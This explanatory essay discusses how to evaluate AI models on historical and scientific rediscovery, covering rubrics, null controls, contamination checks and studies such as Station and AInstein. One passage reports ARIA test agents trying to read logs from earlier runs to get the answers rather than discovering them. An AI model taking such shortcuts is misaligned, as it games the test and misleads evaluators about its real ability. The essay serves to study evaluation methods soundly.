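The simplest remedy is to accept more than one answer. For the baptistery, an evaluator could give full marks for either pope. For a date or a number, the key can be a range. When Assael and colleagues score a date, they count the error as zero if the model's average prediction falls inside the accepted interval, and otherwise as the number of years to the nearer end. This is fair, but a wide range makes the test easy. For the Roman population, a model could pass by luck with any guess between 50 and 150 million.

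Alternatively, the evaluator can mark how the model handles the evidence and give little or no weight to its conclusion. For example, the evaluator could check whether the model noticed that the story of the consecration has no early source, and whether it separated what the documents record from what it inferred. Gemini would have lost marks for inventing a source, whichever builder it named. Hauser and colleagues build a version of this into their key, which labels each feature of a past society as present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent, and the model has to choose among all four. The drawback, at least with essay answers, is that somebody has to judge them, and a model can sound careful without being so.

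A third possibility is to ask for probabilities. Ithaca does this for dates by spreading 100% over the 160 decades between 800 BC and AD 800. Its answer key has the same form, so an inscription that scholars place between 300 and 250 BC counts as 20% for each of five decades. A standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the two. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is the key's probability for an answer and q is the model's. A perfect match gives zero, and larger numbers are worse.

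Suppose, for illustration, that historians put the chance that Gregory was responsible for the baptistery at 60%, with 20% for Alexander and 20% for anyone else. A model that answers 50%, 25% and 25% gets a divergence of about 0.02, while one that answers 98%, 1% and 1% gets about 0.90. A right-or-wrong key would give both models the same mark because both consider Gregory the most likely.

Ideally, several historians who haven't seen the models' answers should supply the probabilities. These measure what historians believe, and in 1950 historians would have given almost no probability to the Linear B tablets being in Greek, as they turned out to be. If a document naming the baptistery's patron were found, the evaluator could discard the historians' probabilities and check how much probability each model had given to the right person.

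## Setting the task and scoring the answer

The same solved case can be an easy test or a nearly impossible one, depending on how the evaluator words the question, which sources the model gets and how many hints it gets. The evaluator then has to score the model's essay, and a careless scoring method can pass an essay with no substance.

### Wording, sources and hints

Here are four invented ways to ask about the Florence baptistery:

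1. Who built the baptistery, when and why?
2. How good is the evidence that Pope Nicholas II consecrated it in 1059?
3. No early source records a consecration in 1059. When else might construction have started?
4. The design borrows from the Pantheon, where only the pope officiated. Which pope of the 1070s was probably responsible?

The last version leaves hardly anything to solve. Eight popes reigned between 1050 and 1090, not counting rival claimants, but only Alexander II and Gregory VII held office in the 1070s, so a model that guessed between them would name Gregory half the time. Even the second version helps a lot, because most scholars since 1794 had accepted the consecration and so had no reason to ask the question.

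Danziger gave the chatbots a hint of this second kind when he "nudged" them towards the problem with 1059. He knew where to nudge only because he had already found the problem himself. ChatGPT and Claude therefore showed that they could check a date once it was pointed out to them, which is much easier than picking it out from all the dates in the literature. His account of the final step also starts after the hardest choices have been made. He writes that only Gregory comes to mind once you set Nicholas aside and think about popes obsessed with ancient Rome. That may be true, but most of the difficulty was in deciding to set Nicholas aside and to think about popes at all.

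An evaluator can check how much a nudge influences the model's answer by giving the same nudge about a well-documented event. Nicholas's consecration of Santa Felicita in 1059 would work well because the papal bull survives. A model that calls both consecrations suspicious is probably just following the questioner's lead. The evaluator can also prepare the hints in advance, release them one at a time and record how many the model needed, which is more informative than recording only a pass or a fail.

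The choice of sources can also hint at the answer if every page in the packet matters, so the evaluator should add some irrelevant pages and some misleading ones. Danziger's article in the *Mitteilungen des Kunsthistorischen Institutes in Florenz* mentions two suitable examples. The chronicler Giovanni Villani reports that two porphyry columns arrived from Pisa in 1117, and one nineteenth-century historian took this as a sign that construction was still going on. But masons had cut into existing stonework a few years earlier to fit the tomb of Bishop Ranieri, who died in 1113, so the lower part of the building was already standing.

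The other is a footnote of 1896, in which the historian Robert Davidsohn claimed to have seen an old note in the baptistery's sacristy recording the consecration of 1059. In a later Italian edition, Davidsohn added that according to Del Migliore the note went back to Senator Strozzi, so the footnote leads back to the same doubtful story and isn't the independent confirmation it appears to be. The packet needs both editions to be a fair test of whether the model checks where a claim comes from, because the 1896 footnote alone gives it no way to discover the connection.

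Models seem to need testing on how they evaluate sources. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history papers of the Polish school-leaving exam. Total scores were close to the maximum, but a recurring error was to reason from what a source said without examining the source itself. A packet containing only reliable sources would not reveal that error.

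### The Station study

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) presents a rediscovery test and documents these choices unusually well. The tasks are in machine learning, but they resemble a historian's in one important way, because the agents have no running score to show whether they are getting closer to the answer.

Station is a software environment in which several AI agents work as a small research community. They run experiments, write papers for one another and exchange messages. Each run started with six agents (three using Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Claude Opus 4.8 and one GPT-5.5) and lasted 300 rounds without human intervention.

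Du and Chung used three papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025 and 2026. The first is about whether a program trained by trial and error on a box-pushing puzzle plans its moves internally. The second is about whether a language model's outputs have "low-rank structure", meaning that a few basic patterns can be combined to approximate all of them. The third is about how recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, remember and forget. Du and Chung gave the agents each paper's question and experimental set-up, such as the trained puzzle program, but not its findings or access to the web.

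Before any Station run, Du and Chung split the main findings of the three papers into 11, 12 and 10 sub-discoveries. Of the puzzle paper's 11, four are about traces of future moves inside the program, four are about how the program forms and revises a plan, and three are about whether altering the traces changes the plan.

The scoring went as follows:

1. Station attempted each task three times.
2. After each attempt, a separate agent wrote up the findings in a report of roughly 8,000 words. It did this three times per run.
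3. GPT-5.5 graded each report three times. For every sub-discovery it had to copy out the strongest supporting passage, or record that there was none, before giving a 1 or a 0. A 1 required the same claim as the original paper, evidence for that particular claim, and no contradiction elsewhere in the report. A partly stated finding got 0.
4. An author of the puzzle paper marked six reports by hand, two from Station and two from each of two rival systems, without knowing which system had produced them or how GPT-5.5 had graded them.

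The author's marks matched the majority of the three automatic gradings on 64 of 66 decisions. That agreement is impressive, and the narrow yes-or-no items probably explain much of it. But the check covered only one of the three tasks, and many of the decisions may have been easy because the rivals' reports contained few of the findings.

The rival systems were Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates work to others, and AI Scientist-v2, which searches a branching tree of experiments. Du and Chung gave each at least as much experiment time as Station had used on average. The table shows the percentage of sub-discoveries each system recovered.

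| Task | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle program | 75.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 to 19.2 |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 70.4 | 33.3 | 32.4 to 37.0 |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9 | 6.7 | 0.0 to 11.1 |
| Average | 62.7 | 15.4 | 14.4 to 20.6 |

The rivals did best on the second task, possibly because of how the question was worded. Du and Chung summarise the question as whether the outputs have low-rank structure "that can support prediction or generation". Somebody who hadn't read the paper might never have thought to look for that structure, and its existence is the paper's first group of findings. Every system recovered at least 86% of that group, and the rivals recovered almost nothing else.

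The question also mentions prediction and generation, but that hint helped much less. Station recovered only 18.5% of the findings about using the structure to predict or generate text, and the best rival recovered 5.6%. Naming a result probably helps more when the agents only have to look for it than when they have to build something to demonstrate it.

Station's other misses fit this. It found nearly all of the traces inside the puzzle program (99.1%) but missed the conclusion that the program plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It recovered 60.5% of the findings that came from altering the traces. On the memory task, it recovered 7.4% of the findings about how more complex networks suddenly drop outdated information. The agents on that task often worked instead on improving the networks' performance, where they had a score to raise. Du and Chung call this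 the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest.

Station also gave its agents two kinds of help that revealed nothing about the answers. One agent supervised the others and kept them to their chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, but was instructed not to suggest topics. Every 50 rounds, the agents had to review their own work as an outside expert might. Without these two features, Station's score on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. A historian who keeps telling a chatbot to dig deeper may be giving it similar help, and should mention this when reporting the result.

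There are two reasons for caution about the headline figure. Chung, who helped design the test, also co-wrote the puzzle paper and so knew one set of answers very well. Fixing the sub-discoveries beforehand and publishing them reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The puzzle paper might also have been in the models' training data. The grader required experimental evidence, so remembering a finding would not have earned credit by itself, but it could still have helped the agents decide where to look.

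The grader marked the reports, which may not contain everything the agents found. Station's reports included 25.9% of the findings on sudden forgetting after 100 rounds, but 7.4% after 300. The drop could be noise, because the runs varied a lot, or the later reports may have left out earlier work.

### Two tasks without a key

Du and Chung ran two further tasks, once each, without a paper to score the answers against. The first concerned subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to a second model trained on number sequences written by the first. Station's agents found that the transfer grew stronger and then weaker as they increased the rank of the training adjustment, roughly its capacity. Todd Nief and colleagues reported the same pattern in a paper released after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

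The agents also found that, at a rank where the transfer had failed, training only the model's early layers restored it. Du and Chung believe this finding is new. In their follow-up, this training raised the model's preference for cats from about 4% to 30%, and the method also worked for four other animals.

The second task was about models that report things that aren't in the images they describe. The agents halved the output of one component in the model's last two layers while it read the prompt, and correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tried the same change on 1,000 new examples, the gain for that model shrank to 0.8 percentage points, though another model gained 12.7 points.

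These results are encouraging but harder to interpret than the rediscovery scores. Du and Chung looked through the output for promising findings and reported those that were new or matched other recent work. They don't say how many findings were neither, so we can't calculate a success rate. A match also doesn't prove that a finding is right, because the other paper may be wrong. Lawrence Feng later found that the rise and fall in subliminal learning disappears if researchers tune the learning rate for each rank and use enough data, so the agents and the human researchers had agreed on a pattern that depended on how they ran the training.

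### Scoring the conclusion or the route

Marking only the conclusion takes less work and leaves less to argue about. But according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can get the right answer from memory, from a misleading correlation or through errors that happen to cancel out. Suppose a model accepts that the baptistery's font arrived in 1128, assumes that this marked the end of construction, and guesses that the work took 55 years. It concludes that construction began in 1073, which would score very well against Danziger's key even though no good evidence supports it.

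How often a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning depends partly on how many answers are possible. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared mathematics problems with a task in which models chose the better of two responses. In mathematics, the models very rarely reached a right answer by invalid reasoning, because there were so many possible wrong answers. In the two-way choice, they often picked the right response but gave a flawed explanation. "Gregory or Alexander?" is also a two-way choice, so an evaluator who asks it learns little from an answer without an explanation.

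Scoring the reasoning is more informative than scoring only the final answer, but it is harder to do well. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four automated judges on solutions with known flaws. The judges caught between 69.5% and 93.8% of the flawed reasoning when the final answer was wrong, but between 41.6% and 67.8% when it was right. They were worst at noticing missing steps. A historian marking an essay that names the right pope may well be lenient in the same way. One simple precaution is to hide the conclusion and mark the argument first.

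Judges also find faults that aren't there. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test built on engineering problems, an AI judge flagged 15 steps in correct answers as mistaken, but an expert agreed on only seven.

### An illustrative rubric for the baptistery

For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), a test based on China's imperial examinations, historians wrote a separate rubric, or list of things that earn marks, for each question. For most of the tasks, they then revised the criteria after seeing the AI models' answers, so that the marking wouldn't be too coarse. Du and Chung fixed their criteria before running the models. Revising can let the marker change the criteria to suit the answers, but without revision, gaps that nobody foresaw remain. An evaluator can avoid most of both problems by revising the rubric on trial answers, freezing it, and then collecting new answers to score.

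The following rubric is only an illustration. No one has used it in a test, and another historian might reasonably weight it differently.

| Part | Item | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Date | 2 | Construction began in the 1070s (1 mark for the 1060s or 1080s) |
| Conclusion | Kind of patron | 1 | A pope or his circle |
| Conclusion | Name | 1 | Gregory VII or Alexander II |
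| Conclusion | Motive | 1 | Restoring order after Bishop Mezzabarba |
| Route | The 1059 consecration | 2 | 1 for finding that it has no early source, 1 for explaining why that matters |
| Route | The 1128 font | 1 | Finding that the lease behind this date mentions no font |
| Route | Physical evidence | 2 | 1 for using the stonework or radiocarbon dates, 1 for stating their limits |
| Route | Pantheon | 1 | Connecting the design with the pope's role there |
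| Route | Contrary evidence | 1 | Dealing with something that points to another date |
| Route | Fact and inference | 1 | Keeping the two apart and inventing no sources |

Now imagine that a model gives this answer:

> Bishop Ranieri began the baptistery around 1075. No source from before the seventeenth century mentions a consecration in 1059, although many records survive of popes consecrating lesser churches. The stonework is close to that of Santi Apostoli, first documented in 1075, but masons may have kept the same habits for decades. Baptism had fallen into disorder under Bishop Mezzabarba, so a new bishop had good reason to build. The columns that came from Pisa in 1117 don't prove a later start, because masons had already cut into existing stonework to fit Ranieri's tomb. No document names the patron, so all of this is inference.

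The conclusion earns 3 marks out of 5, with two for the date, one for the motive and none for the patron. The route earns 6 out of 8, losing one mark each for the font and the Pantheon. A second model that writes only "Gregory VII began it in the 1070s" gets 4 out of 5 for its conclusion and nothing for its route. A key that accepts only Gregory's name would wrongly rank the second model above the first. Ranieri is a plausible answer, since he became bishop in 1071 or 1072, held the post for some forty years, and has a prominent tomb in the building.

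A single total of 9 out of 13 would hide this difference, so the two parts are better reported separately. The route items are biased towards Danziger's route because they are based on it. A model that reached the 1070s through other clues would lose marks. To reduce this bias, the evaluator could reserve a mark or two for relevant evidence that isn't on the list, or ask a scholar who favours Guido Tigler's later date to review the rubric before anyone uses it.

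A model's scores on separate questions may also be a poor guide to how well it does on a whole task. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on separate questions and then on full research projects that drew on the same skills. The leading models did well on questions about planning how to make a molecule, but struggled to produce valid multi-step routes. On certain metal compounds, the models did poorly on the questions, yet three of them found the best compound among 1.37 million within 100 suggestions. A model could also handle each clue about the baptistery correctly but fail to combine them, which is roughly what Danziger thinks happened.

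### Null controls

An evaluator should try to fool a rubric before trusting it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) shows how badly a respected test can fail. Scientists often simplify a complicated system by replacing its many variables with a few. A standard requirement, called closure, is that the future of those few variables can be predicted from them alone.

The paper tested an empty model that turns every state of the system into zero. Its next value is always zero, so it predicts its own future perfectly but describes nothing about the system. On 129 published chaotic systems, the model passed the closure test 124 times. The five failures occurred because the calculation produced undefined values, such as a division by zero, and not because the model was empty. A second test, which checked whether the simplified version preserved certain measurements chosen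 in advance, rejected the model on all 129 systems.

Two rates summarise how a test behaves:

- The *null acceptance rate* is the number of null answers the test accepts, divided by the number submitted.
- The *positive acceptance rate* is the number of known good answers the test accepts, divided by the number submitted.

The paper measured how often null models and correct models were accepted, using 24 artificial systems whose correct simplification was known. Closure alone accepted 47 of 72 null models, a null acceptance rate of 0.65. The two tests together accepted none of the 72 null models and all 24 correct ones, giving rates of 0 and 1. Both rates matter because a test that rejects everything also has a null acceptance rate of 0. On the 129 chaotic systems, the combined tests accepted none of the serious candidates either. The paper attributes this to its simple linear method being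 unable to find a good simplification of such systems, but those results can't show that the tests would recognise one.

For the baptistery, the null answers might include these:

- An empty answer, which says only that the evidence allows no conclusion.
- A vague answer that fits any key: "Powerful patrons built the baptistery in the eleventh or twelfth century, drawing on Roman models to express faith and ambition." Danziger, Tigler and the defenders of 1059 could all agree with this.
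- A good essay about the wrong church, such as San Miniato al Monte.
- A scrambled answer that contains all of Danziger's clues but attaches them to the wrong claims, for instance by using the Pantheon to prove the date of 1059.
- A weakened answer, which retreats from "Gregory built it" to "some papal influence cannot be excluded". The paper calls this a vacuous repair, a term it takes from work on automated mathematics.

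A strict marker using the illustrative rubric would give the vague answer no marks, but a lenient one might give it marks for the date, the patron and the Roman models. The control would show such leniency before any real answers came in.

If the essay about the wrong church, San Miniato, scored almost as well as a real baptistery essay, the rubric would mostly be measuring general knowledge of Florentine churches. *EngTrace* made the same kind of comparison when it scored answers by how many of a problem's intermediate results they contained. Twelve wrong answers from the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash contained on average 67% of the intermediate results for their own problem, but only 14% of those for a closely related one.

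The variety of the null answers matters more here than their number. The paper measures variety with the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each type's share of the null answers. Six null answers of six different types score 6. Five vague answers and one essay about the wrong church score about 1.6, barely better than the score of 1 for a single type.

The positive controls should include Danziger's argument in another historian's words, and a shorter version without his favourite phrases. If the marker rejects these, the rubric probably rewards particular words. The controls should also include a well-argued case for Alexander II, since either pope is correct under the answer key.

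Rejecting every null isn't enough, as the paper's title suggests. In one of its experiments, a test labelled internal features of small language models by the word each feature was most associated with. The test rejected all 16 null features, but when the researchers removed features it had accepted, only 45% affected the model's predictions of the labelled word in the way the label implied. A second kind of intervention raised the supported share to 70%, so some of the apparent failures came from the removal check itself.

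A historical answer can also pass a good rubric and still be wrong. Testing it further requires checking a consequence that played no part in the argument. For example, if construction began in the 1070s, new mortar samples from the lower walls should date from about then, provided the dating works.

### Repeated runs and human baselines

A single failure is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answers vary. Even a model that succeeds 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. A single success can also mislead. A model that gets the answer one time in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting it at least once in ten tries, so an evaluator who reports only the best of ten attempts could make a fairly unreliable model look capable. It is better to fix the number of runs beforehand and report them all. In the October paper's experiment with renamed scientific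 disputes, for instance, the model judged each version twelve times, with the order of the options randomised.

Du and Chung's procedure produced 27 scores per task, but from only three runs of the research. Grading one report three times only shows whether the grader is consistent, and the runs themselves could differ greatly. Station recovered none of the findings about prediction and generation in one run and half of them in another.

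Asking several models does not replace repeated runs, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Song and colleagues found that, on 22 questions about making a class of porous materials, four leading models from different companies got the same four wrong. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all missed Danziger's answer, but this was weaker evidence than three independent failures would have been.

A model's score also needs a human score for comparison. Trzoss and colleagues could compare their models with the students who had sat the same Polish exams, though that comparison doesn't show how professional historians would do. For the baptistery, the natural comparison group would be medievalists who haven't read Danziger, given the same packet and time limit as the model. Danziger took years and could follow any lead, so his success is not a fair baseline for a chatbot answering a few prompts.

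Such a comparison might favor the AI systems. Most of the specialists who wrote about the building after 1794 would have scored zero on the item about 1059.

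## When the model has already seen the answer

A model that has read Danziger's article could get full marks on the baptistery rubric without interpreting anything. It might also have got the answer from its training data, a web search, the wording of the prompt or a file left in its working folder. An evaluator can check each of these routes, but none of the checks is complete.

### Training data

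The easiest check is to compare an article's publication date with the model's knowledge cutoff. But scholars usually discuss a finding in talks and drafts before the article appears, so the model may have seen the answer even if the article was published after the cutoff. An evaluator can also search the training text if the developer has released it, though most leading developers keep it private. A search finds copies of the answer but may miss paraphrases and translations.

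As with Tigler's dating, the evaluator can also turn off search and ask the model directly who has argued that a pope built the baptistery. A model that can't answer might still recognise the solution when given the clues, much as people who forget a name can pick it out of a list.

A blind condition removes the names to test whether the model recognises the case. If the model does equally well without them, its success probably doesn't depend on remembering the case, though it could still recognise the case from other details.

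### The renaming experiment

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers used a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They showed it five scientific episodes, each with two rival explanations, and asked which explanation was the "reinterpretation", meaning roughly a simpler theory that makes the same predictions.

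Three of the episodes came from the history of physics. Einstein's relativity dropped the aether, the invisible medium that Lorentz's theory kept. Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported a new kind of ordered solid, now called a quasicrystal, but Linus Pauling argued that it was ordinary crystals grown together, or "twinned". Astronomers who found distant exploding stars unexpectedly faint could explain this by dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, or by grey dust between the stars and Earth. The researchers constructed the other two episodes as controls.

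The model saw each episode in three versions. The first used the real names. The second replaced every identifying term but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The third replaced the terms and withheld the statistics. The model judged each version of each episode 12 times, for a total of 60 trials per version. Guessing would get half right.

| Episode | Trials per version | Named | Renamed | Renamed, no statistics |
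|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 12 | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 12 | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed controls | 24 | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 60 | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Random guessing would score 87% or higher only about five times in a billion. Neither renamed score differed meaningfully from guessing. The direct comparison between the named and renamed versions is less secure, since a gap that large would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred (p = 0.03). Supplying the statistics didn't help, so the model wasn't failing for lack of them. The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as though it is recalling rather than judging.

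Relativity stayed at 100% because its mathematics is recognisable even after the variables are renamed. The theory contains the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This expression is common in physics textbooks, and replacing v with another letter doesn't change its form. A historical case can have the same problem. An eight-sided church beside a cathedral, in a city whose bishop lost his post after a trial by fire, is still recognisable as Florence's baptistery when every name is false. An evaluator can ask the model to identify the renamed case, and the disguise has failed if the model succeeds. Even a model that can't identify the case might still use a familiar pattern without being able to name it.

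The paper does not claim that the result holds beyond these five episodes. It also notes that renaming alone can change how well models do at primary-school arithmetic, where there is no famous episode to recall.

Removing the names can also lower accuracy for reasons other than memory. In the table, it lowered accuracy from 89% to 64% on the three real episodes and from 83% to 25% on the controls, which are made up and so have no history for the model to remember. A reader who sees "dust" knows roughly what dust does, but loses that help if the text calls it "component K". A score of 25% is also worse than guessing, so something in the renamed controls may have pushed the model towards the wrong choice, but two controls are too few to tell what.

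### A rough estimate of recall

The overall scores do allow a rough estimate of how much the model recalled. Suppose it recalls the answer to a share *r* of the named items and gets all of those right. It answers the rest as well as it answers renamed items, at the blind rate *b*. Its accuracy on named items, *a*, is then:

a = r + (1 − r)b

Solving for *r* gives:

r = (a − b) / (1 − b) = (0.87 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.75

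By this estimate, the model recalled about three-quarters of the answers. Using the version without statistics as the blind rate gives a similar estimate of 0.72.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The model is always right when it recalls something. If its memory is sometimes wrong, the true share is higher.
- Renaming removes recognition and nothing else. If the names also made the text easier to understand, the estimate is too high.
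- The disguise works. If the model still recognises some renamed items, *b* already includes recall and the estimate is too low.
- The items it recalls are no easier or harder than the others.

The second assumption looks doubtful. The formula gives 0.78 for the made-up disputes used as controls and 0.69 for the three real episodes, but the model can hardly have remembered more about made-up disputes than about real ones. So 0.75 is better read as a measure of how much the model relied on the names, both for their meaning and for any memories they triggered.

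The third assumption fails for relativity, but this doesn't show up in the result because an item that scores 100% both ways adds the same amount to *a* and *b*, and the formula gives the same answer without it. We therefore can't learn anything from the estimate about the episode the model most clearly recognised.

For a historical case, a plausible invented city is probably a better replacement for Florence than "City X". The evaluator could also change the names in a second, obscure case that the model is unlikely to have memorized. If accuracy falls as much there as in the first case, the renaming is making the task harder.

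### Clues in the wording

The wording of a question can reveal an answer the model has never read. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, tried to prevent this in a test based on machine-learning papers. They first described the project as turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without their field's terminology. In the full study, they used recent papers and tried to remove the solution from each problem.

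A language model read a paper's abstract and wrote a problem statement that had to preserve the challenge without mentioning the paper's solution. The model criticised and revised its own draft, and then a second model accepted it or sent it back. Another model gave each statement penalty points for leaking the solution, being ambiguous, sticking too closely to specifics and departing from the original problem. The average penalty, on a scale from 0 to 10, was about 2.5 for two of the three models that wrote statements and 3.5 for the third. Because the penalty combines four faults, a low score doesn't rule out leaks.

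The models then had to propose a solution from the statement alone, without web search. On 1,214 papers accepted for ICLR 2025, the most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, proposed solutions that the judge considered workable for more than 70% of the problems, but it matched the published solution at most 19% of the time. The other two models, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B, matched it about 6 to 8% of the time.

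Mishra and colleagues see this gap as evidence that the models were solving problems and not just recalling solutions. That seems fair for the solutions that differed from the published ones, though nobody has built or tested any of them. It is weak evidence about the matches, which could come from memory, reasoning or both. GPT-OSS-120B's training data runs to June 2024, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers may have been public by then.

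For a cleaner comparison, 20 researchers judged solutions to problems from ICLR 2026 submissions, which came after all the models' cutoffs. The researchers didn't know which solutions came from models. Excluding ties, they thought the model's solution did more to solve the problem than the published one in 73.5% of comparisons. But they often disagreed with one another, and their agreement on this question was 0.16, not far above the chance level of 0.

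One of the matches shows how hard it is to remove every clue. The problem was to build an associative memory for hierarchical data, and two models independently arrived at the paper's main idea of extending a well-known memory design into hyperbolic space. Hyperbolic space suits branching structures, and machine-learning researchers had used it for hierarchies for years. The phrase "hierarchical data" may have been enough to suggest the idea, although no judge would call it a leak.

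The models did worse when the solution came from a more distant field. For example, one paper speeds up AI agents with an idea from computer processors, which start work on probable next steps before confirming that those steps are needed. Two models instead proposed saving earlier results and compiling the code. The models may be limited in their ability to draw analogies, or this problem statement may have contained no useful hint.

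A historian can test a prompt by showing it, without the sources, to colleagues who know the period but not the case. If several of them guess the answer, the prompt reveals too much. This check can miss a clue that a model could use but those colleagues don't recognize.

### Search results and leftover files

Evaluators can control search more tightly than training data. Mao kept papers from before and after a chosen date in separate collections. Each question needed a list of the earlier papers it was based on, and a program rejected any question that cited a later one. This stops a model from finding the answer through search, but it can't detect what the model learned in training, which Mao treats as an unsolved threat.

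A historian using a commercial chatbot has to rely on cruder methods, such as turning search off or reading the list of pages the chatbot cites. The list would show that the chatbot had opened Danziger's article, but it might not show that a preview in the search results had already named Gregory VII. Restricting results by date isn't completely safe either, because an encyclopedia article first published in 2005 can include a theory from 2024.

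Agents that can open files have another way to find the answer. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes tests at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, in which agents had to work out the laws of invented worlds by running experiments. In early runs, some agents could see logs from previous attempts and tried to read those instead of discovering the laws themselves.

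Rowstron and Chadha don't call this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence and the agents' task was to solve the problem. But it let one run benefit from another's discoveries, so they isolated the runs and restricted what the agents could remember. They also recommend an audit trail that records which experiment produced each observation, though it can only cover the channels its designers thought to monitor.

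A historian could make the same mistake by leaving a draft article in a folder of scanned charters. Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations, so they might repeat a solution the historian discussed with them the week before.

ARIA's invented worlds were also meant to address the problem of answers appearing in training data. The five worlds loosely resembled chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects, but each had about five rules that don't apply on Earth. Agents had three to six instruments and up to 24 hours. Agents using GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. Those using Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. In each of the other three worlds, agents using either model found no more than three of the five rules.

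These scores are somewhat generous because ARIA counted only the best of each model's three runs in each world and didn't penalize agents for adding false rules. Even so, the scores are hard to explain as recall, because the rules weren't in any textbook.

A second ARIA test asked agents to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material at the lowest experimental cost. Some agents could keep notes from one run to the next, but a filter removed the exact quantities, so the notes could include advice like "check a promising result twice" but not the recipe. Neither the notes nor the ability to write code reliably improved the scores, and some agents wasted time writing elaborate programs.

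ARIA keeps the details of its five worlds secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules are fair or the scoring is right. ARIA also notes a risk that a world designed with a language model's help might accidentally suit language models.

Invented cases are harder to make for history than for arithmetic. Lianne Leddy's ledger could use an invented currency because the rules of arithmetic don't change. If an evaluator invented a medieval city, with charters, quarrels and an unexplained church, somebody would have to decide why the imaginary patron built the church, and the test would partly measure whether the model shared that person's ideas about medieval people.

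### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Testers can also keep an answer out of training data by using one that nobody has published. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had such an answer when Google asked him to try Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating agents built on its Gemini models. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that his group chose to give the system questions they had already investigated.

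Penadés's group studied pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel similarly to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Penadés wanted to know how cf-PICIs had reached so many different species. After years of work, his group found that they take tails from a variety of phages, and each kind of tail can let them into different hosts.

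Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses after two days. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) that the first matched the group's unpublished finding and that some of the others suggested new lines of research. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés suspected that somebody had broken into his computer, and he emailed Google, which confirmed that the system hadn't looked at his files.

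But much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 the group published a paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails to spread in nature, and Co-Scientist had that paper. At the time, the researchers thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICIs could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly by overlooking a restriction that had held the researchers back.

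Penadés acknowledged that "everything was already published, but in different bits," in a *New Scientist* article that Fanatical Futurist (2025) reposted, but he credited the system with putting the bits together. He also said he had received no money from Google. The article gave the system less credit, saying that it had been fed everything it needed, so the idea wasn't entirely new.

Google's accounts emphasise what was unpublished. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, write that the system had "only minimal background information" and reached the hypothesis independently. Google DeepMind's later account says the result was known only inside Penadés's lab. That is true of the final result, but the account does not tell readers that the finding about stolen tails had been in print since 2023.

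The two sides mostly agree about the facts and disagree about how much credit the last step deserves. The 2023 paper supplied the central idea but not the complete answer, so this wasn't contamination in the strict sense, and a literature search for the finished hypothesis wouldn't have revealed the overlap. Still, the researchers had written the paper themselves and hadn't seen how to get from it to the answer. Swanson's fish oil proposal also came from combining published work, as do many good historical interpretations.

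An evaluator could find out how much the 2023 paper contributed by asking the question again without supplying it, using restricted search and a model whose training cutoff is before the paper appeared.

### Why a public answer may not help

Penadés's group also tried other AI systems, and none of them found the answer. Some failed even when the group gave them the paper describing it. The article doesn't name the systems or quote their replies, so we can't tell what went wrong.

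An answer is even easier to lose in training, where thousands of pages repeat an older theory and only a few describe the new one. A model might also be able to describe the new theory when asked about its author but fail to mention it when asked about the building. Either could explain why the chatbots missed Danziger's answer more than a year after he published it.

Mao offers some larger-scale evidence. Language models proposed research questions in astronomy for four historical cutoffs between 2010 and 2024, and Mao checked whether later papers had answered them. For the last cutoff, those papers came out after the models were trained. If the models had been relying on specific findings from their training data, later papers should have answered more of their questions from the earlier periods. But the share answered was about the same for the earlier periods as for the last one, and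 no higher than for questions made by filling in random templates.

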